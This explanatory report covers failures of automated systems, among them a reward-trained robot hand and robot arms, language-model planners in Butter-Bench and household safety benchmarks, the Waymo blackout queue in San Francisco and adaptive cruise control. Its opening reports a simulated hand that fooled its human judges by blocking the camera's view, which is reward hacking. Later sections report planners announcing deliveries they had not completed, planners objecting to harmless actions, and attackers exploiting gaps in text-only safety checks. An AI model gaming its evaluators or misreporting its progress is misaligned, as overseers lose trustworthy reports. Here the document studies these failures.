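In reinforcement learning, a policy learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, and it may learn to earn the reward without doing the task. In 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots with rewards based on people's judgements of short video clips. One simulated hand that was meant to grasp an object learned instead to place itself between the camera and the object, where it appeared to the judges to be grasping it. The researchers responded by adding lines to the scene that made depth easier to judge.

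The reward depended on how the scene looked from one camera angle. Like the copying policy, the hand's policy scored well for a reason its designers had not considered. The hand's policy found its shortcut through trial and error, while the copying policy's shortcut was already present in the demonstrations.

A real robot arm trained by imitation, without reward, produced a similar result. *ReViP* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested the arm, controlled by π0, on picking up a cup and carrying it to a goal. The researchers deliberately closed the gripper too early, so that the joint state matched a successful grasp while the cameras showed that the gripper had missed the cup. In 46 of 50 trials, the arm went on to the goal without the cup. When the researchers replaced the joint state with zeros, it did so in only 17 trials and went back for the cup in the other 33.

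Li and colleagues call this false completion. If an arm makes the right movements with an empty gripper, a monitor that tracks only its joints could wrongly register the task as complete, just as people who saw only one camera view misjudged the simulated hand.

### What the remedies cost

Hiding joint state is the most tested remedy, but how much it lowers success depends on how developers do it. When Li and colleagues replaced joint state with zeros, false completion fell, but success in normal trials also fell from 70 to 40 percent. If they did not retrain the model, some of that drop may come from giving it an input unlike anything in its training. Zhao, Lu and colleagues trained without joint state from the start and saw no drop in success at the original table height. To get good results at the new heights, however, they had to express actions as movements relative to the gripper's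 current position, and the 90 cm table also required the wide-angle cameras.

Joint state is also a backup for the cameras. *Blackout vs. Freeze* (2026), a study of camera faults in vision-language-action models, found that joint state improved both task success and joint behaviour when the researchers removed the robot from the images.

Hiding the joint state only some of the time, as in the LessWrong post, is a compromise. In Lu, Xia and colleagues' eight simulated tasks, random hiding did better than always providing the joint state in seven and tied in one, but it did better than cameras alone in only three. Their own method reduces how much the policy learns from joint state when the motion changes. It beat cameras alone in all eight tasks, but it needs an extra model to estimate when those changes occur. Adding noise to the joint state needs no new hardware, but in the pen task the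 policy still failed 19 of 30 trials at the higher table.

All these methods require developers to know which input is causing the trouble. According to the LessWrong post, the team knew only because they had watched the robot fail. Li and colleagues keep every input and have a second vision-language model describe the task's progress to the policy. On their simulated tests for false completion, this raised success from 36 to 59 percent and increased the time per decision from about 45 to 62 milliseconds.

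Corrective data address the gap between the held-out test and the closed loop more directly. In a method called DAgger, the policy controls the robot, an expert labels the situations it gets into with the action they would have taken, and developers retrain the policy on the enlarged data. A robot stuck at rest would generate many examples labelled "move". *Vision-based Autonomous Driving for Unstructured Environments Using Imitation Learning* (2022) applies this to a vehicle whose cloned policy had not learned to recover from its own errors. DAgger requires expert time, and it is risky because a flawed policy controls a real machine. De Haan and colleagues report needing orders of magnitude fewer expert labels by asking the expert only about situations where candidate policies disagree.

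Simulation removes the physical risk and lets developers start a robot in situations that demonstrators rarely create. In *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023) vary the starting state to work out which inputs a policy should ignore. They prove that, under certain assumptions, their method never hides an input that the expert used, but they tested it on only two simple systems, a pole balancing on a cart and a two-jointed arm. For a humanoid's balance policy, developers could simulate starts in which the robot is hanging, lying down or being carried. They would need more computing time and a simulator that models ropes and hands realistically, and they would have to anticipate situations such as hanging from a crane.

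## When a language model's plan is sensible in words and unsafe for the robot

A policy that turns sensor readings directly into movements, like those in the previous section, usually needs a fairly specific task. To handle a request such as "tidy the kitchen", many robots use a language model that breaks the request into steps and leaves the movements to other software. People can easily read and check the steps, but a plan that reads well may still be dangerous to carry out, because the description of a movement leaves out much of what makes it safe.

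### A planner, its skills and a short report

*Butter-Bench* (Sharrock, Petersson and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual design as a hierarchy. A language model, the planner, decides what to do next, and an executor, often a vision-language-action model, turns that step into joint angles and gripper positions. The robot maker Figure uses a fairly small language model as its planner, which keeps response times short, and Google DeepMind has tuned a version of its Gemini model for the role.

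The planner works in a loop. It receives the request, recent images and a list of skills such as "open", "pick up" and "place on top", then chooses a skill. The executor carries it out and sends back a new image or a line of text, and the planner chooses again. In *SafeAgentBench*, Yin, Pang and colleagues (2024) gave simulated household robots 17 such skills. Their controller translated each skill into simpler commands after checking, for example, that the object was within reach.

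This design lets a team replace the arm's controller without retraining the language model, and it lets a supervisor stop a bad plan before anything moves. But each handover carries only the information its format can hold. "Pick up the glass" doesn't include a grip force or an estimate of how slippery the glass is. The language model may have little basis for supplying either, because, as Ma and colleagues point out, the text it learned from rarely records where a hand pressed, in which direction or against how much friction.

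Describing a scene in words also loses information about timing and uncertainty. A controller updates its commands many times a second, while a language model may take seconds to choose a step, so its plan can depend on where a person was standing some time ago. The vision software may be barely able to tell whether a mug is full, but the description "mug on table" omits that uncertainty. The report sent back to the language model is just as incomplete, since "success" may mean only that the gripper closed.

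### A constructed example with a bowl of soup

This example and its numbers are invented. Someone on a sofa tells a robot, "Bring me the soup while it's hot." As the robot carries the bowl over, a child steps out in front of it.

| Part of the system | What it does | What it does not pass on |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | Plans to pick up the bowl, carry it to the sofa quickly and hand it over | That the contents can scald someone |
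| Perception | Locates the bowl and labels it "soup" | How full the bowl is, and how certain the estimate is |
| Carrying skill | Holds the bowl level and sets a speed of 1 metre a second | That the load can spill |
| Controller | Brakes at 3 m/s² to avoid the child | That it braked hard enough to disturb the load |
| Report to the planner | "Stopped for obstacle, bowl in gripper" | That there is hot soup on the child |

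Each step is reasonable by itself. The robot hurried because the person wanted the soup hot, and a robot should brake for a child. But when the bowl slows down, the soup's surface tilts and rises at the front rim by about r × a/g, where r is the bowl's radius, a is the braking rate and g is 9.8 m/s². If the bowl has a radius of 8 cm and the soup is 1.5 cm below the rim, an ordinary slowdown of 1 m/s² raises the soup by 0.8 cm, and none spills. Braking at 3 m/s² raises it by 2.4 cm, so soup spills over the front, towards the child.

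The controller could not have solved this by braking more gently. The soup stays in the bowl only if the robot brakes at 1.8 m/s² or less, and at that rate it needs 28 cm to stop. If the child is 25 cm away, the robot must either spill the soup or hit her. At half the speed, it could have stopped within 7 cm without spilling anything. The time to prevent the accident was therefore when the language model chose "quickly", but the fullness of the bowl and the braking limit were not part of its input. (Reaction time and sloshing, which the calculation ignores, would make things worse.)

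The accident fits Ma and colleagues' claims about such failures. The person wanted the soup carried quickly, but that was unsafe for this load. If the soup had been 4 cm below the rim, the same hard stop would have spilled nothing, so the words "carry the soup quickly" are not enough to judge whether the plan is safe.

The estimate of the soup's level may also be wrong. If the soup is only 0.5 cm below the rim, even the ordinary slowdown spills it. If the perception software had reported a range of 0.5 to 2.5 cm, the carrying skill could have moved more slowly or checked the level again, which is the kind of response the survey recommends.

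The survey is more convincing as an explanation than as evidence. It attributes its example of a fragile glass slipping from a fast-moving gripper to a test called SAFEL. But *IS-Bench* (Lu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists SAFEL as a symbolic simulation without images. A symbolic simulation tracks facts such as "the glass is on the table" and normally doesn't model friction, so the slipping glass is probably an illustration rather than a test result.

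### A real robot at the top of the stairs

Butter-Bench, from Andon Labs, tested planners on a real, small wheeled robot built on an iRobot base. The robot had a camera, lidar and a tray but no arms, so that the test would measure only the planner, not difficult movements. At each step, a language model chose an action such as driving a set distance, turning, taking a photo, going to a point on a map or sending a message.

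Six models each attempted six office tasks five times. The tasks were all parts of delivering butter to someone. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, succeeded in 12 of its 30 runs (40 percent). Three people who operated the robot through a web interface, without knowing the tasks or the layout in advance, averaged 95 percent.

One task required the robot to wait until the recipient had confirmed taking the butter. The models did this in only 10 percent of runs. In one run, Grok 4 announced the delivery and sent the robot back to its charger six seconds later, before anyone could reply. "Deliver, then return to charge" is a sensible plan, but Grok 4 acted as though announcing the delivery had completed it. The human operators scored only 67 percent on this task, so the messaging system was probably part of the problem.

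The incidents most relevant to safety happened by accident during testing. The planner sent the robot down stairs, and began avoiding stairs only after the team added to its instructions that the robot had wheels. Going downstairs is a normal step in a plan written for a person, but one missing fact made it dangerous for this robot. Sharrock and colleagues observe that nobody could list every such fact for a more complex robot.

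In another incident, the planner sent the robot towards some stairs to photograph them as a warning to the staff, and the robot drove off the edge. The failure came from combining a safe, even considerate goal with a drive command that was too imprecise to use so close to the stairs. The team doesn't say how many such incidents occurred, so we can't tell from its account how often these failures happen.

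### Household hazards in simulation

Simulations allow many more trials. Lu, Chen and colleagues built 161 household scenarios containing 388 safety risks, with no attacker and no harmful requests. In one, a robot must put an apple on a plate, but it can't see that the plate is dirty until it opens the cabinet. The simulator checks whether the robot cleans the plate first, because if the robot cleaned it afterwards, the final scene would look tidy but the apple would be contaminated.

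GPT-4o completed 81.3 percent of the tasks but only 33.8 percent safely, even though its instructions included a general reminder to consider hazards. In other words, more than half of its completed tasks involved a safety violation. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, completing 42.5 percent safely. (The paper's introduction puts safe completion below 40 percent, which its own results contradict.)

GPT-4o was much better at taking precautions after a risky action than before one. It satisfied 81.5 percent of the safety conditions that applied afterward, such as turning off a burner it had used, but only 16.7 percent of those that applied beforehand, such as moving a bottle of oil away from the burner. Lu, Chen and colleagues suggest that a model can work out the later precautions from the written history of its actions, but has to examine the scene to identify the earlier ones. Marking the visible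 objects with boxes helped the models notice hazards. Captions that the models wrote themselves did not help, probably because they seldom included exact distances, such as the distance between the bottle and the flame.

In *SafetyALFRED* (2026), researchers asked models questions to test whether they recognised household hazards, then gave them a household goal and checked whether they also dealt with the hazard. The table shows the results for Gemini 2.5 in percent.

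| Hazard | Correct answers to questions | Dealt with during the task |
|---|---|---|
| Fire | 100 | 100 |
| Misuse of an appliance | 100 | 92.9 |
| Food spoilage | 100 | 91.7 |
| Damage to property | 85.7 | 35.7 |
| Unsanitary conditions | 92.9 | 28.6 |
| Falls and trips | 76.5 | 11.8 |
| Average | 92.5 | 60.1 |

The average combines very different results for different hazards. Gemini handled fire, appliance and spoilage hazards almost as well in action as in words, but it usually left tripping hazards in place. The percentages are consistent with groups as small as 12 to 17 tasks, so the exact values are uncertain, but chance alone can't explain a fall from 76.5% to 11.8%.

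Yin and colleagues mostly tested whether robots would refuse harmful requests, but 50 of their 750 tasks were long, ordinary ones. In one, the robot had to cook a potato and then water a plant, and turn the burner off within two steps of turning it on. Nine planning designs, all using GPT-4, gave very different results. One, Lota-Bench, completed 49 percent of these tasks safely and 28 percent unsafely. Another, KARMA, which adds a memory, completed 70 percent safely and 11 percent unsafely. GPT-4 is an old model, but the comparison is still useful because the language model stayed the same while the software around it changed.

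### What may not transfer to a real home

These simulators omit much of the physics that makes the soup dangerous. In Lu, Chen and colleagues' formal model, a given action in a given state always has the same result. A robot in their test can fail to clean a plate, but the test isn't designed to measure how often a wet plate slips from its grip. Their scenarios also have no people moving about, which they acknowledge as a limitation.

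The simulator in SafeAgentBench has no "wet" state, so it cannot record that a robot has poured water onto something. Its physics can also cause accidental collisions that spoil a sound plan. Yin and colleagues therefore judged most plans in two ways, by checking the simulated room afterwards and by asking GPT-4 whether the written plan was likely to work. On detailed hazardous requests, the two methods could differ widely. Lota-Bench carried out 60 percent of the requests according to the room check, but 38 percent according to GPT-4. For another design, MLDT, the figures were 54 and 69 percent. Reading a plan is evidently a poor substitute for running it, although some of the disagreement comes from the simulator's defects.

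*Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (2026) finds that tests of embodied systems remain concentrated in household simulators. Such tests can underestimate or overestimate how often a real robot would fail. A real home adds slippery objects, moving people and poor lighting, which would create more failures. But a real robot may also have better cameras than the simulated one, and an owner who can answer questions.

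Butter-Bench used a real robot instead of a simulator, but it tested only one, which had no arms, in one building. None of these experiments therefore measured grip force or friction. They provide good evidence that planners overlook hazards and that imprecise movement can make a sensible plan fail. The claim that missing information about forces causes accidents is plausible, but it rests mainly on physics and on how engineers build the interfaces, so how often such accidents happen is unknown.

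### Why the gap interests security researchers

Many safeguards for language models check text, such as the request, the plan or the reply. Feng and colleagues point out that these checks do not establish whether an action respects the robot's physical limits or its surroundings, and that a request with no harmful words can lead to a hazardous movement. An attacker may therefore not need to make the planner write anything alarming. If the danger lies in the state of the room, the plan may pass a text check, as the soup plan probably would. An attacker could also interfere with what the robot senses without changing any text.

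Later layers may not catch the problem. Ma and colleagues note that a controller can satisfy all its own safety constraints while carrying out an unsafe goal. For instance, it could put a metal tin into a microwave with smooth, gentle movements.

A planner can also refuse a request and still miss the physical risk. When Butter-Bench pressured planners to misuse their access to an office, GPT-5 declined to share the text on an open laptop. But when the person offered to come and close the laptop, GPT-5 told him where it was, which left the machine itself unprotected.

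A system may recognise a danger and still not refuse the instruction. *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026) reports that in AGENTSAFE, a simulated test with hazardous instructions, many systems perceived the hazards but failed to plan safely around them.

The same missing check can allow both accidents and attacks. The soup accident needs a full bowl, a fast robot and a child to coincide by chance, but an attacker can look for such a combination or try to arrange it. A low accident rate in normal use is therefore weak evidence of how well a robot would withstand an attack.

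### Whether a better planner would be enough

One remedy for a planner that overlooks hazards is a more capable model, and there is evidence that this helps. In IS-Bench, the largest model in the InternVL3 family completed 32.3 percent of tasks safely, compared with 19.9 percent for the smallest. *EMBGuard* (2026), which trains separate models to check a robot's plans, reports that doubling the checker's size from two to four billion parameters raised its accuracy in identifying hazards from 6.6 to 23.4 percent, though the larger checker still got most hazards wrong.

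Models also do much better when someone names the hazards. GPT-4o satisfied 91.2 percent of the safety conditions when they were written into its instructions. Lu, Chen and colleagues conclude that the main weakness is noticing risks, not acting on them. *SafetyALFRED* seems to suggest the reverse, because Gemini 2.5 answered questions about hazards well and then failed to act. The two findings are compatible if performance depends on whether the prompt draws attention to the hazard, as a question about a loose rug does and a request to fetch a cup does not. A better planner might learn to check for hazards without being prompted.

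The scenarios contain 2.4 risks on average, so a planner that addressed each risk independently 91.2 percent of the time would still miss at least one in about a fifth of them. With the full list of conditions, GPT-4o completed 67.5 percent of tasks safely, but the other 32.5 percent includes tasks it did not finish.

Extra caution can reduce the number of tasks a model completes. When GPT-4o was told to identify risks before planning, its overall completion rate fell from 81.3 to 53.8 percent, and it completed no more tasks safely than before. Gemini 2.5 Pro's overall rate fell only from 78.8 to 75.0 percent, and its rate of safe completion rose by ten points. This suggests that the trade-off shrinks as planners improve. But in EMBGuard's tests, the same Gemini model correctly recognised only 42.8 percent of safe cases as safe, and people would soon switch off a household robot that objected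 to more than half of all harmless actions.

Training a planner specifically for robots has not clearly helped. Google's robotics version of Gemini succeeded in 8 of 30 runs in Butter-Bench, compared with 12 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. That difference could easily be due to chance, and Google has not said exactly which Gemini 2.5 model the robotics version came from. Yin and colleagues found that changing the language model changed the average refusal rate for detailed hazardous requests by less than three percentage points, but all four models they compared are old.

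Newer models have not eliminated the problem. *CAPSafe* (2026) tests household actions and plans with models including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and reports hazards caused by each. Stronger models have come out since, and their hazard rates may be much lower.

A better planner would probably have prevented the soup accident by telling the robot to move slowly, since people carry hot soup carefully without calculating anything. The robot at the stairs is a harder case, because the planner had already identified the hazard and its plan was meant to report it. Choosing a safe distance required an estimate of how far the robot might overshoot. A stronger model could guess a generous margin or learn one from previous moves, but engineers could also have the drive command return its likely error along with the next photograph.

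## Why Waymo cars stalled in the San Francisco blackout of December 2025

When a Waymo robotaxi cannot determine how to proceed, it can request help from remote staff. During a power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025, so many cars requested help at once that the staff fell behind, and cars stood in the streets waiting for a response.

A substation fire had cut power to about 130,000 homes and businesses, nearly a third of the utility's customers in the city, Fortune reported. Many traffic lights went dark. Drivers are supposed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where everyone stops and then takes turns crossing. Waymo programs its cars to do the same, and they crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that Saturday, according to Waymo's 23 December blog post, *Autonomously navigating the real world*.

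Sometimes, though, a car requests confirmation from remote staff that it is safe and appropriate to cross, and waits for a reply. Waymo (2026) explained this in a filing to the California Public Utilities Commission (CPUC), which regulates robotaxi services together with the DMV. The times below come from that filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (SFMTA, 2026), which sets out records from the city's dispatchers, firefighters and transit staff.

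| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 12:00 p.m. | The first signals go dark; according to Waymo, its cars have no notable trouble with them for several hours |
| 2:20 p.m. | The first fire crew reaches the substation and has to move a Waymo car that is blocking traffic |
| About 3 p.m. | Waymo starts recalling cars because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 p.m. | Requests for confirmation rise well above their usual level, and answers slow down |
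| 5:14 p.m. | An ambulance sets out and meets a stopped Waymo car, which delays its arrival by 40 minutes |
| 5:55 p.m. | Waymo suspends rides and speeds up the recall |
| 6 to 8 p.m. | The city receives its largest number of reports about robotaxis |

Between noon and 11 p.m., 829 Waymo cars drove in the affected area. They made 1,593 stops that the CPUC counts as stoppages, in which a car stands for at least two minutes and cannot proceed without outside help. In more than 96 percent of these, the car eventually drove on by itself. In the rest, at least 63 according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority, people had to fetch the car. SFCTA also refers to more than 1,500 stalled robotaxis, but it seems to have confused stops with cars. Waymo points out that ordinary congestion and other drivers caused some of the stops, so 1,593 is an upper limit on the long stops caused by dark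 traffic signals.

The city identified 42 incidents involving robotaxis between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, Waymo cars blocked public transit, delaying one transit vehicle by 41 minutes. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline for first responders 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, mostly on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. The hotline was therefore a second overloaded queue at Waymo, and the city had seen signs of this problem before. In June 2025, dispatchers called the hotline five times but got no effective response until the mayor sent a text message.

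SFMTA concedes it can't cleanly separate the problems robotaxis caused from those the blackout caused. But the car at the substation was in the way well before 5 p.m., so there were already some problems in the early afternoon.

### Why asking works until every car asks

For a single car, asking a person to check the picture when a signal looks dark is a sensible precaution that takes only a few seconds. The signal may look dark because of glare or because a lorry hides the lit lamp, and a car that wrongly treats a red light as a four-way stop could drive into fast cross traffic.

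Designers must separately decide what a vehicle does when nobody answers its request for help. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) told Senator Edward Markey that his company's driverless trucks would carry out a safe manoeuvre, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo told Markey that its cars can find a place to pull over if they lose their connection to staff. That rule did not cover cars at dark signals that had a working connection but nobody free to answer, so they kept waiting.

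Waymo had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of about 3,000 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). It has not published how many were on duty on the evening of the blackout. The company told Markey that it plans staffing from past requests, by city and time of day, and from projected trips and mileage. It also said that agents answer in seconds on average, and that cars settle the vast majority of their questions themselves before an agent replies.

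Sharing agents in this way is efficient when cars need help for unrelated reasons. Suppose each of 3,000 cars independently needs an agent 1 percent of the time. On average, 30 cars need one at any moment. The standard deviation is √(3,000 × 0.01 × 0.99), or about 5, so the number needing help will almost never reach 70.

If a blackout gives 800 of those cars the same reason to request help, and a tenth of them need an agent at the same moment, that makes 80 requests. The other 2,200 cars still add about 22, and the total of about 102 is too many for the 70 agents, although no car has become much worse at driving. In Perrow's terms, the shared staff tightly coupled cars that were miles apart, because a request from one car made another wait longer.

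### A worked queue

A calculation with invented figures shows how sharply the waiting can grow. Let 800 cars drive in the blackout area, and let each reach a dark signal after every 2 minutes of driving. An agent needs 30 seconds per answer, so 70 agents can give at most 140 answers a minute. Every car is either driving or stopped for an answer, which gives

cars = throughput × (driving time between questions + response time)

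Throughput is the number of questions that agents answer per minute, and response time includes both waiting for an agent and getting the answer.

If 25 percent of crossings prompt a question, a car drives for 8 minutes between questions. As long as an agent is free, each answer takes half a minute, so the 800 cars ask about 94 questions a minute (800 ÷ 8.5). The staff can answer 140 a minute, so they keep up. About 47 cars (94 × 0.5) are stopped at any moment.

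At 50 percent, a car drives for only 4 minutes between questions. If every car had a free agent, throughput would be 800 ÷ 4.5, or about 178 questions a minute, but the staff can handle only 140. Solving 800 = 140 × (4 + response time) gives a response time of about 1.7 minutes. About 240 cars are stopped, 70 with an agent and 170 waiting for one.

| Crossings that prompt a question | Answers per minute | Time stopped per question | Cars stopped |
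|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 94 | 30 seconds | 47 |
| 50% | 140 | 1 minute 43 seconds | 240 |
| 75% | 140 | 3 minutes 3 seconds | 427 |
| 100% | 140 | 3 minutes 43 seconds | 520 |

Doubling the number of requests per crossing therefore leaves five times as many cars stopped. The staff reach their limit at about 38 percent, but the queue still settles at a fixed length beyond that point because a waiting car cannot send another request. Adding agents also has a large effect. In the 50 percent case, 19 more would reduce the number of stopped cars from 240 to about 89, assuming that requests arrive evenly.

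Blocked streets would make the delays worse because agents need longer to judge a jammed junction. If each answer took 45 seconds, the same staff could give only 93 a minute, and the number of stopped cars in the 50 percent case would rise from 240 to 427. Cars would also start sending requests about obstacles, including other stopped robotaxis. Slow traffic would make cars reach dark signals less often, but only by holding them up elsewhere.

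The invented traffic is much heavier than what Waymo reported. Seventy agents giving 140 answers a minute could have answered one question for each of the 7,000 crossings in 50 minutes, but the outage lasted all afternoon and evening. The real agents must have had less capacity than those in the example, or the requests must have arrived closer together. According to Waymo's reply to Markey, the 70 agents serve every city and each may answer only the types of request they are certified to handle, so fewer than 70 may have been available for these requests. Answers may also have taken much longer than 30 seconds. Waymo has not released the figures that would settle this, and according to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey's *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), all seven companies he questioned refused to disclose how often their vehicles need help.

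### Robotaxis in one another's way

Bryant Walker Smith, an autonomous vehicle researcher, noticed in pictures of the blackout that some robotaxis were blocking others. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that clearing such a jam may require freeing particular cars first, which is difficult if the company's software and remote staff treat each car as independent.

The order in which agents answer requests matters, as well as how many they answer. A resident told Fortune that five Waymo cars were crowding the junction outside his flat. If cars like these stand in a line and an agent answers the fourth one first, that car still cannot move. By the time it reaches the junction, the traffic has changed and it may have to ask again, so the agent's first answer was wasted. Smith suspects that robotaxi companies in general handle overloaded queues badly, and he warns that poor sorting can cause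 longer delays than the staff shortage alone would. He was speculating, before Waymo had confirmed the backlog, and Waymo has not described how it ordered the requests.

Philip Koopman told Fortune that the event was an "operational management failure", because Waymo could not handle so many cars needing help at once. He saw no sign of a software failure in the cars, and said Waymo should have suspended service as soon as they started having trouble. The worked queue supports his point about timing. In the 50 percent case, removing 170 of the 800 cars would have ended the wait for an agent, and about 70 cars would have been stopped for half a minute each. Waymo took nearly an hour to suspend rides after requests surged. But suspending service doesn't clear the streets immediately, because cars still have to cross dark junctions on the way to a depot. That may be why reports to the city peaked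 after 6 p.m.

Koopman's distinction between operations and software is less clear than it sounds, because both contributed to the stall. The software had the cars wait with no time limit, and the company's staffing made the wait long. Either could have been acceptable if the other had been different, which makes the stall an interaction failure. It was also a coherent-logic failure, because the cars were still following a rule meant for a small fleet when hundreds of them were on the road. Waymo says it set up the confirmation checks during its early deployment and that they worked in smaller outages.

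In a Reuters analysis carried by the Cyprus Mail, Missy Cummings, who directs the Autonomy and Robotics Center at George Mason University, said the US government should regulate remote operations and require a backup for catastrophic failures, since remote staff are there to help when the automated system doesn't respond as it should. Backup staff would shorten a queue, but they couldn't help a car that had no phone network or was blocked by another car. Both she and Koopman want companies to meet extra permit conditions once their fleets pass a certain size. Koopman worries most about an earthquake, in which far more cars could stop while rescuers need the same streets.

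### What changed afterwards

Waymo told the CPUC that it had added an alert for sudden rises in requests about dark traffic signals, so that its staff can respond sooner. It also introduced a way to mark a region as blacked out, which gives cars there more context so that they send fewer confirmation requests.

At a San Francisco Board of Supervisors hearing in March 2026, Waymo's Chinmay Jain said the company could increase the supply of remote assistance along with demand, according to KQED's *Is Waymo Ready for Another Emergency?* (2026). He also said the agents' location had made no difference during the blackout. Supervisor Bilal Mahmood was incredulous that the city might depend on staff in the Philippines, where about half of Waymo's agents work. The number of free agents affects a backlog far more than their distance, which adds a delay of about a tenth of a second each way by Waymo's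 figures. But Jain's answer leaves open how quickly extra agents can start, and the queue grows until they do.

At a California Public Utilities Commission conference on 9 January, a Waymo representative acknowledged a "small number of instances" in which stalled cars obstructed first responders, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). Waymo claimed confidentiality for its stoppage data that day but released the totals three weeks later. It argued that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issue for the commission's rulemaking to address. San Francisco, by contrast, asked for mandatory emergency plans that grow with fleet size, joint exercises with city agencies, and public data on where and how long cars stop.

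The DMV told Reuters that it was drafting rules to hold remote staff to high standards, including for responsiveness. California has since adopted rules that let police cite the operators of driverless cars and, from 1 July 2026, let authorities use emergency geofencing to keep the cars out of a designated area (Maxwell (2026), in *As Waymo Works to Solve Problems, It Creates New Ones*).

### The jam of 4 July 2026

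Three days after the geofencing rules took effect, Waymo cars got stuck again, this time after a fireworks display at the Golden Gate Bridge. ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reports that dozens were stranded in the Presidio, a park beside the bridge, while SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars* (2026) reports around a dozen. Some were stuck so long that their batteries ran out and tow trucks had to remove them. Waymo blamed extreme congestion and, in a statement to Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I’m home*), unplanned road closures.

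One part of the jam closely matches Smith's description. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reports that a disabled Waymo car stopped at Lake and Arguello streets, and a line of other robotaxis waited behind it instead of driving around it. Human drivers further back slowly realized that the line wasn't moving and overtook the cars one by one. Waiting behind a stopped car is usually right at a junction, but here each robotaxi that waited became another stopped car for the next one to wait behind.

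The July jam tested whether Waymo could notice that many cars were in trouble in one place and keep others away, and the company had made too little progress on that since December. The jam did not test the fix for blackouts because, according to the reports, it was caused by crowds and closures rather than dark signals. The reports also don't establish whether remote staff fell behind again.

### Baidu's stalled cars in Wuhan

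The closest parallel elsewhere happened in Wuhan, China, on 31 March 2026. At least 100 robotaxis from Baidu's Apollo Go service stopped on busy roads, according to Singh's *Robotaxi chaos in China as Baidu cars stall mid-traffic after system glitch*. Apollo Go had more than 1,000 driverless cars in the city. Police blamed a "system failure" and reported no injuries.

凤凰网科技's *萝卜快跑武汉“趴窝”百日* (2026), written 100 days after Baidu's robotaxis stalled in Wuhan, attributes the stop to a lost connection with Baidu's cloud platform, which made the cars stop where they were as a fallback. It also reports several rear-end collisions and passengers stuck on an elevated road for almost two hours. In FintecDaily's *用户实测萝卜快跑武汉部分区域可呼叫车辆，停摆四个月后重启* (2026), a passenger recalled that customer service had told him there was a network fault. Baidu had still not published the cause in September, so the explanation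 remains unconfirmed.

If that account is correct, the connection itself failed in Wuhan, so more staff would not have helped. In San Francisco, the cars could reach the staff, but the staff were busy. In both cities, a large fleet depended on one shared service, and the cars stopped in traffic when they lost it.

China suspended robotaxi authorizations for several months after the Wuhan incident and resumed them in July (San Vicente, 2026, *La Chine autorise de nouveau la circulation des robotaxis*). Apollo Go returned to some outlying districts of Wuhan in August. A draft mandatory national standard would require a car to choose a reasonable response using its onboard system when communication is unstable or remote assistance fails. This would address the problems in both Wuhan and San Francisco, provided that regulators do not consider stopping in a busy lane reasonable.

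### What a car loses by asking less

Waymo's main remedy for blackouts is to have its cars request human confirmation less often. This shortens the queue of requests but removes a check that Waymo added for safety. Whether the tradeoff is worthwhile depends on how well the blackout marking replaces the information a person would have provided.

Knowing that it is in a marked outage area could make the car much more certain that a signal is dark, because dark signals are common there. Suppose, using invented figures, that one signal in 1,000 is dark on a normal day and that the software mistakes one working signal in 1,000 for a dark one. A signal classified as dark then has only about a 50 percent chance of being dark, so it makes sense for the car to ask for confirmation. In a marked area where 90 percent of signals are dark, the same classification would be wrong only about once in 9,000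 times, so the car could safely skip the question.

But the marking has to be updated as the signals are repaired. Once 90 percent of the signals have power again, the classification is wrong about once in 110 times, and a car still relying on the old marking may treat a working red light as a four-way stop. A map also can't show whether other drivers are taking turns or a police officer is waving traffic through. An agent looking at the junction might see this, but it could also make a mistake, as the agent in Michigan did about the school bus.

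Waymo could limit the loss by keeping the check for junctions where the car detects something unusual, such as a person in the road, and dropping it where the car is only unsure whether the traffic light is off. It could also have a car clear the junction and pull over if it gets no answer within a set time. That would help only where the car can move safely without an answer, and often the car requested the check because it could not tell whether moving was safe.

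If Waymo cuts staff as its cars send fewer questions, a blackout may stop just as many cars as before. The company told Markey that requests per mile are falling and that it will adjust staffing accordingly. In the queue example, reducing the share of crossings that prompt a question from 50 to 25 percent cuts the number of stopped cars from 240 to 47. If Waymo also halved the number of agents to 35, they could answer only 70 questions a minute, and 240 cars would be stopped again.

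## How cruise control that is stable in each car amplifies braking in a line of cars

The robotaxis in the San Francisco blackout delayed one another partly because they all needed answers from the same staff. Cars can also disturb one another just by driving in a line. Adaptive cruise control (ACC) holds a car at a set speed and slows it to keep its distance from a slower car ahead. ACC is much simpler than a robotaxi's software, and the driver remains responsible for the car. But it is an unusually clear example of working parts that form a faulty system, because engineers can derive the failure exactly and have measured it on test tracks and public roads.

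The failure starts when one car slows a little. Each car behind it slows slightly more than the one ahead, until a driver far back has to brake hard for no visible reason. A line of vehicles has string stability if a speed disturbance does not grow as it passes from car to car.

### The rule in each car

Most ACC systems try to keep a constant time gap, according to Korbmacher, Khound and Tordeux (2025), in *Understanding Collective Stability of ACC Systems*. The time gap is how long a car would take, at its current speed, to cover the distance to the car ahead. At 25 metres a second (56 mph), a time gap of 1.2 seconds is 30 metres. Makers do not publish their controllers, so researchers approximate them with a formula:

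acceleration = k₁(gap − h × own speed) + k₂(speed of car ahead − own speed)

Here h is the desired time gap, k₁ sets how strongly the car corrects a wrong distance, and k₂ sets how strongly it corrects a difference in speed. The gap excludes the few metres that the car keeps even at a standstill. With k₁ = 0.1, k₂ = 0.5 and h = 1.2 seconds, the car slows at 0.5 m/s² if the gap is 5 metres too short. Closing on the car ahead at 1 m/s adds another 0.5 m/s².

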